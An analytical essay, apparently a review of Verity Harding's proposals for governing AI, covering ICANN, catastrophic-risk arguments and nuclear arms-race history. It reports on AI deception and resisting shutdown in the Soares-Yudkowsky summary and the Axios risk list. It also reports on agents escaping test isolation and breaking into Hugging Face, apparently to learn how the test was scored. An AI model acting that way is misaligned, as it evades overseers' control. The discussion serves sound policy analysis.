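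Countries without leading AI companies have fewer options for regulating AI. Britain could regulate IVF through the clinics and laboratories on its own territory, but Williams doubts that one nation's example is much use for a global industry. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems. British law applies to these organisations, but they did not design the systems and often cannot easily fix them.

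The internet case seems to fit better in one respect, because companies were part of ICANN from the beginning. Williams thinks the internet is the example most directly relevant to the digital era. But reviewers have raised three objections to Harding's suggestion that ICANN might be a model for governing AI internationally. Halpern notes that ICANN lacks a government's means of enforcement and that private companies own the AI systems it would have to oversee. Aylett adds that ICANN regulates internet addresses and not what people do with the internet, which she calls "a much bigger can of worms". Chesterman likewise describes its remit as exceptionally narrow and easy to define.

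ICANN's narrow remit largely explains why it can manage without strong enforcement powers. Everyone who uses the internet benefits when each address leads to only one place. A company that ignored the shared system and invented its own addresses would mainly make itself harder to find. AI safety rules create the opposite incentive. If one developer spends six months testing a model and its rival doesn't, the rival may win the customers. A body that can only coordinate will struggle with this, because it most needs compliance from the members most tempted to break the rules.

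ICANN therefore fails as an institutional model for restraining AI companies. It could still suit tasks where the companies' interests coincide, such as agreeing on a common format for labelling AI-generated images. Halpern accepts that a community-run body might at least work out "rules of the road". Harding's broader lesson, that engineers, companies and officials can run something together, still holds, but it covers only cooperation, which is easier than restraining companies.

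Harding does not seem to have replied to these criticisms of ICANN, but she recognises the companies' power. She told Khalili that the major laboratories are complicit in the talk of an arms race, because it "accrues power to them" by suggesting that only they can be trusted with the solution. She also expects continued rivalry to end in excessive government control over AI.

Her proposed coalition of middle powers is the closest she comes to a remedy. She points out that even the United States and China cannot develop everything themselves, so other countries can use their critical minerals, scientists and markets to bargain. This could plausibly give them leverage over companies that need customers abroad, but little of the proposal comes from her three histories. The superpowers led the negotiations on space, Britain regulated its own laboratories, and the US government supervised ICANN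 for eighteen years. In none of these cases did a group of countries use its buying power to change how foreign companies built a technology.

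## Does the approach give too little weight to catastrophic risk?

Harding's fifth premise is that the AI dangers that most deserve attention are ones good politics can handle. The main argument against it is that people in her three histories could notice mistakes and then change course. If nobody could undo the first serious failure of an advanced AI system, those histories would be a poor guide to preventing it.

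### Learning from mistakes

In space, IVF and surveillance, the people in charge survived their mistakes and still had the power to correct them, although the corrections were slow and partial. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled several satellites, including Britain's first. A year later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in space. British fertility clinics once routinely transferred several embryos at a time, and about a quarter of IVF births were of twins or triplets. The regulator tightened its rules, and the share fell below a tenth. In 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the US government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

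Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, argue that people will not get that chance with AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Engineers can experiment on weaker systems because they can switch off or retrain one that misbehaves. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could stop them from doing either, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to do so. Developers would therefore have to rely on methods they had tested only on weaker systems, and those methods would have to work the first time.

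That would rule out the way most industries become safe. In Harding's anthology, the digital entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox presents aviation as a model for AI. Computer Weekly quotes her crediting aviation's safety record to a culture of vigilance and learning that has "evolved over decades". Much of what airlines learned in those decades came from investigating crashes.

The irreversibility argument comes from the wider debate about AI, and nobody seems to have put it to Harding directly. The Irish Tech News reviewer comes closest, calling AI an "utterly existential challenge", but bases this pessimism on humanity's record with global warming. Scialom's review, carried by Nordot, ends by warning that it "could be too late", meaning too late to deal with AI's interference in daily life. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman mentions that a "surprising fraction" of AI developers fear the technology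 will turn on humanity, but he does not use this to criticize Harding's book.

This criticism only partly fits Harding's cases. The Outer Space Treaty and the fourteen-day rule both banned things that nobody had yet done, so her histories give some support to acting early against a danger that nobody has yet seen. But mistakes in those rules would have been tolerable. Parliament could have changed the fourteen-day limit if it had turned out to be a bad one, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky describe a situation in which early action also has to be correct.

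A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third question matters most for Harding. If AI improves gradually, and systems fail visibly while people can still stop them, governments can learn from the failures and her histories become relevant again. The irreversibility argument holds against her only if AI improves suddenly, hides its failures, or fails visibly while governments do nothing.

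Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to history. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes their claim that history is full of catastrophic risks that people "minimised and ignored", from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. The reviewer answers that it is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but accepts that someone can be a "serial doom-monger, and still be right". Both of the pair's examples show that people ignore warnings, but the world survived and learned from them, as it did in Harding's cases. Governments eventually phased out leaded petrol, and Soviet engineers modified their other reactors of the Chernobyl type. However, a failure that ended humanity could not have a precedent, so its absence from the record proves little.

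### Harding's case against extinction fears

Harding gave her fullest answer to such fears in *Beware the Squirrel*, published in May 2023 while she was working on the book. She says that "superintelligence AI systems are not going to cause human extinction". She had heard similar warnings between 2015 and 2017, and she thinks the idea gained new support because ChatGPT has a "human-ish voice".

Harding says that AI is dangerous and worries her. She expects people to use it for work it cannot do, for decisions a human should make, and in ways that upset the relationship between a democratic government and its citizens. But she thinks those who warn of extinction have not explained clearly how it could happen "in the physical world", and that their cause takes money from more urgent work.

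Her complaint about the missing mechanism is much stronger against some fears than others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets out the main ones: people might use AI to make biological weapons or cripple essential infrastructure, an autonomous system might deceive its overseers and resist shutdown, or AI might improve itself faster than anyone could follow. The danger from biological weapons requires no speculation about an AI's goals. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, so people already understand how a disease can kill on that scale. If AI made such a disease easier to create, the catastrophic risk would have a clear physical mechanism.

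Extinction is harder to explain. A disease would have to reach almost everyone, and an AI that outlived humanity would need to keep power stations and factories running without people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chess novice cannot name the moves a grandmaster will use to win, but can still be sure of losing. This is a fair answer to a demand for details, but everyone knows that skill decides a chess game, whereas people disagree about whether intelligence would be enough to defeat eight billion humans who start out in control of the factories.

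Harding could be right about extinction and still be wrong to think that ordinary politics can handle the worst dangers of AI. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but are more divided over whether everyone would die. A takeover could be permanent even if nobody died.

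Harding anticipates the reply that even a 0.01 per cent chance of wiping out humanity would justify trying to prevent it. In a world of about eight billion people, that chance equals about 800,000 expected deaths. That is a good reason to spend something, but how much depends on whether the money would lower the risk. Harding answers that funds are limited. Independent research on AI ethics relies heavily on philanthropists and governments, and she argues that whatever they give to long-term risk is no longer available for work on bias or accountability.

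That is true of any single fixed budget, but the total may not be fixed, because some donors who fear extinction would never have paid for research on biased hiring software. Settling the matter would take figures on what funders gave to each kind of work before and after the alarm of 2023. Harding also points out that technology companies give their safety and ethics teams a fraction of what they spend on building AI. This weakens her case, because it suggests that both kinds of research compete for money much more with AI development than with each other.

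There is better evidence on whether talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments tested members of the public rather than grant-makers, so they do not refute Harding's claim about funding. They do count against the broader claim in her subtitle, that worries about AI killing everyone are "distracting from the real problems".

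### Events since 2023

Thirteen days after Harding's essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lila Ibrahim, the first chief operating officer of DeepMind, Harding's former employer, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Three years later she told Fortune (2026) that it would still "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". In September 2026 a former DeepMind employee became the latest of several AI researchers to warn that AI could "kill all humans", according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

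Some of them put numbers on the danger. Fortune reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. These figures are personal judgements, not calculated from data, and they do not supply the mechanism Harding asked for. Executives may gain from making their products sound powerful, though a former employee has less reason to do so. But in 2023 Harding wrote that she had thought the "fearmongers" were "largely confined to the fringe", and that description no longer fits.

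Harding does not appear to have publicly changed her view. When she spoke to Khalili in June 2026, she neither repeated nor withdrew her earlier comments about extinction. She warned that rivalry would make AI systems less safe, but the worst outcome she described was political, with governments holding too much power over AI and smaller countries reduced to "vassal states".

A month after that interview, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. One online forum user wrote in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* that they had privately doubted that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible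 in the next few years, but that the incident changed their mind.

The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can escape the conditions their developers set and act together without permission. Harding underestimated this kind of danger in her 2023 essay. But the break-in is weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The agents do not seem to have been trying to hurt anyone, and overpowering humanity would take far more than breaking into a computer network.

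People also noticed the failure and responded. METR investigated within weeks, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). So far this looks like the kind of correctable mistake found in Harding's histories. Soares and Yudkowsky would expect that too, since they think early systems are too weak to prevent correction. The incident therefore can't show whose view is right, but the response to it will show whether governments and companies learn from failures while correction is still possible.

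### The bomb and the arms race

Harding objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons largely because of how the comparison affects people's behavior. Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She told Khalili that the idea came partly from people who sincerely thought AI was dangerous and wanted democracies to "hold the keys". It also suited opponents of regulation, who could say that any new rule would let China win.

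Donald Trump has combined fear of AI with the wish to beat China. Halpern's essay in The New York Review of Books quotes him telling two technology investors that AI is "very scary" but that "we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China will. Fear of the technology became a reason to build it faster, which is what worries Harding.

Her view has some historical support. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the war historian Lawrence Freedman argues in the anthology that domestic pressures can trap states in a competition as much as any real need can. A familiar example is Kennedy, one of Harding's heroes, who campaigned for president in 1960 on a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

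In her essay in the anthology, Harding calls competition between countries over AI inevitable, and in The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI* she grants that there is "some truth" in the arms-race story. She claims that the arms-race label makes the rivalry worse. Her favourite precedent fits this claim poorly, because the contest in space was also called a race and still produced a treaty. Even the nuclear arms race led to a partial test ban in 1963 and limits on missiles in 1972. These cases show that talk of a race does not prevent agreement, though it may make agreement harder.

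Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, treats the races as fact and draws on nuclear history to argue that they are dangerously uncontrolled. He finds that only money and physical limits restrain the companies and the superpowers, and he sees little sign of an arms control agreement. If he is right, changing the vocabulary will not slow anyone down. But he and Harding are closer than their language suggests. Both are alarmed that so little governs the competition, and they disagree mainly about which history is useful.

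The bomb is a much more useful comparison than her three cases in one respect, because its worst failure would also have been irreversible. Governments had to learn how to avoid nuclear war from near misses. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to war, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders. This is some evidence that people can manage a danger without first suffering the catastrophe, but it is only one case, and luck played a part.

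We can also learn more from nuclear history about checking that the other side is complying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that by early 1963 the American and Soviet disagreement over banning all nuclear tests came down to how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. AI negotiators could easily end up with a similar agreement that bans only what is easy to detect.

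The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. AI is easier to copy and hide than a bomb, and far more people have a good reason to want it. Governments could keep nuclear weapons to themselves without depriving anyone of much, because a warhead has no use in a hospital or a school. AI, unlike a bomb, could also choose its own targets. A nuclear state may be safer if its rival has the bomb too, because each can deter the other. But a state that built an AI it could not control would endanger itself along with everyone else, even if it built one first. Leaders who believed this would have a stronger reason to stop than nuclear powers ever had, but each may expect its own system to be the one that stays under control.

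Harding can therefore reject the arms race without rejecting catastrophic risk. Soares, for example, rejects the race because of the risk. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, he argues that the United States, China and other countries should join together to stop superintelligence. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) more mildly urges readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously without using it as an excuse to escalate the rivalry with Beijing. The Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* supports the link between racing and danger for AI that would match people at most mental tasks. If competition does make developers less careful, taking catastrophic risk more seriously would strengthen Harding's case against the arms race.

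Soares could use Harding's history to argue for a worldwide freeze. A freeze would require hostile powers to agree on a limit before any of them had crossed it, and the Outer Space Treaty shows that this can happen. The treaty is much less useful as a model for enforcing a limit. According to Asterisk, Soares and Yudkowsky would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, a policy that more mainstream safety organisations consider impossible to carry out. The space treaty does not even require states to allow inspections of satellites before launch.
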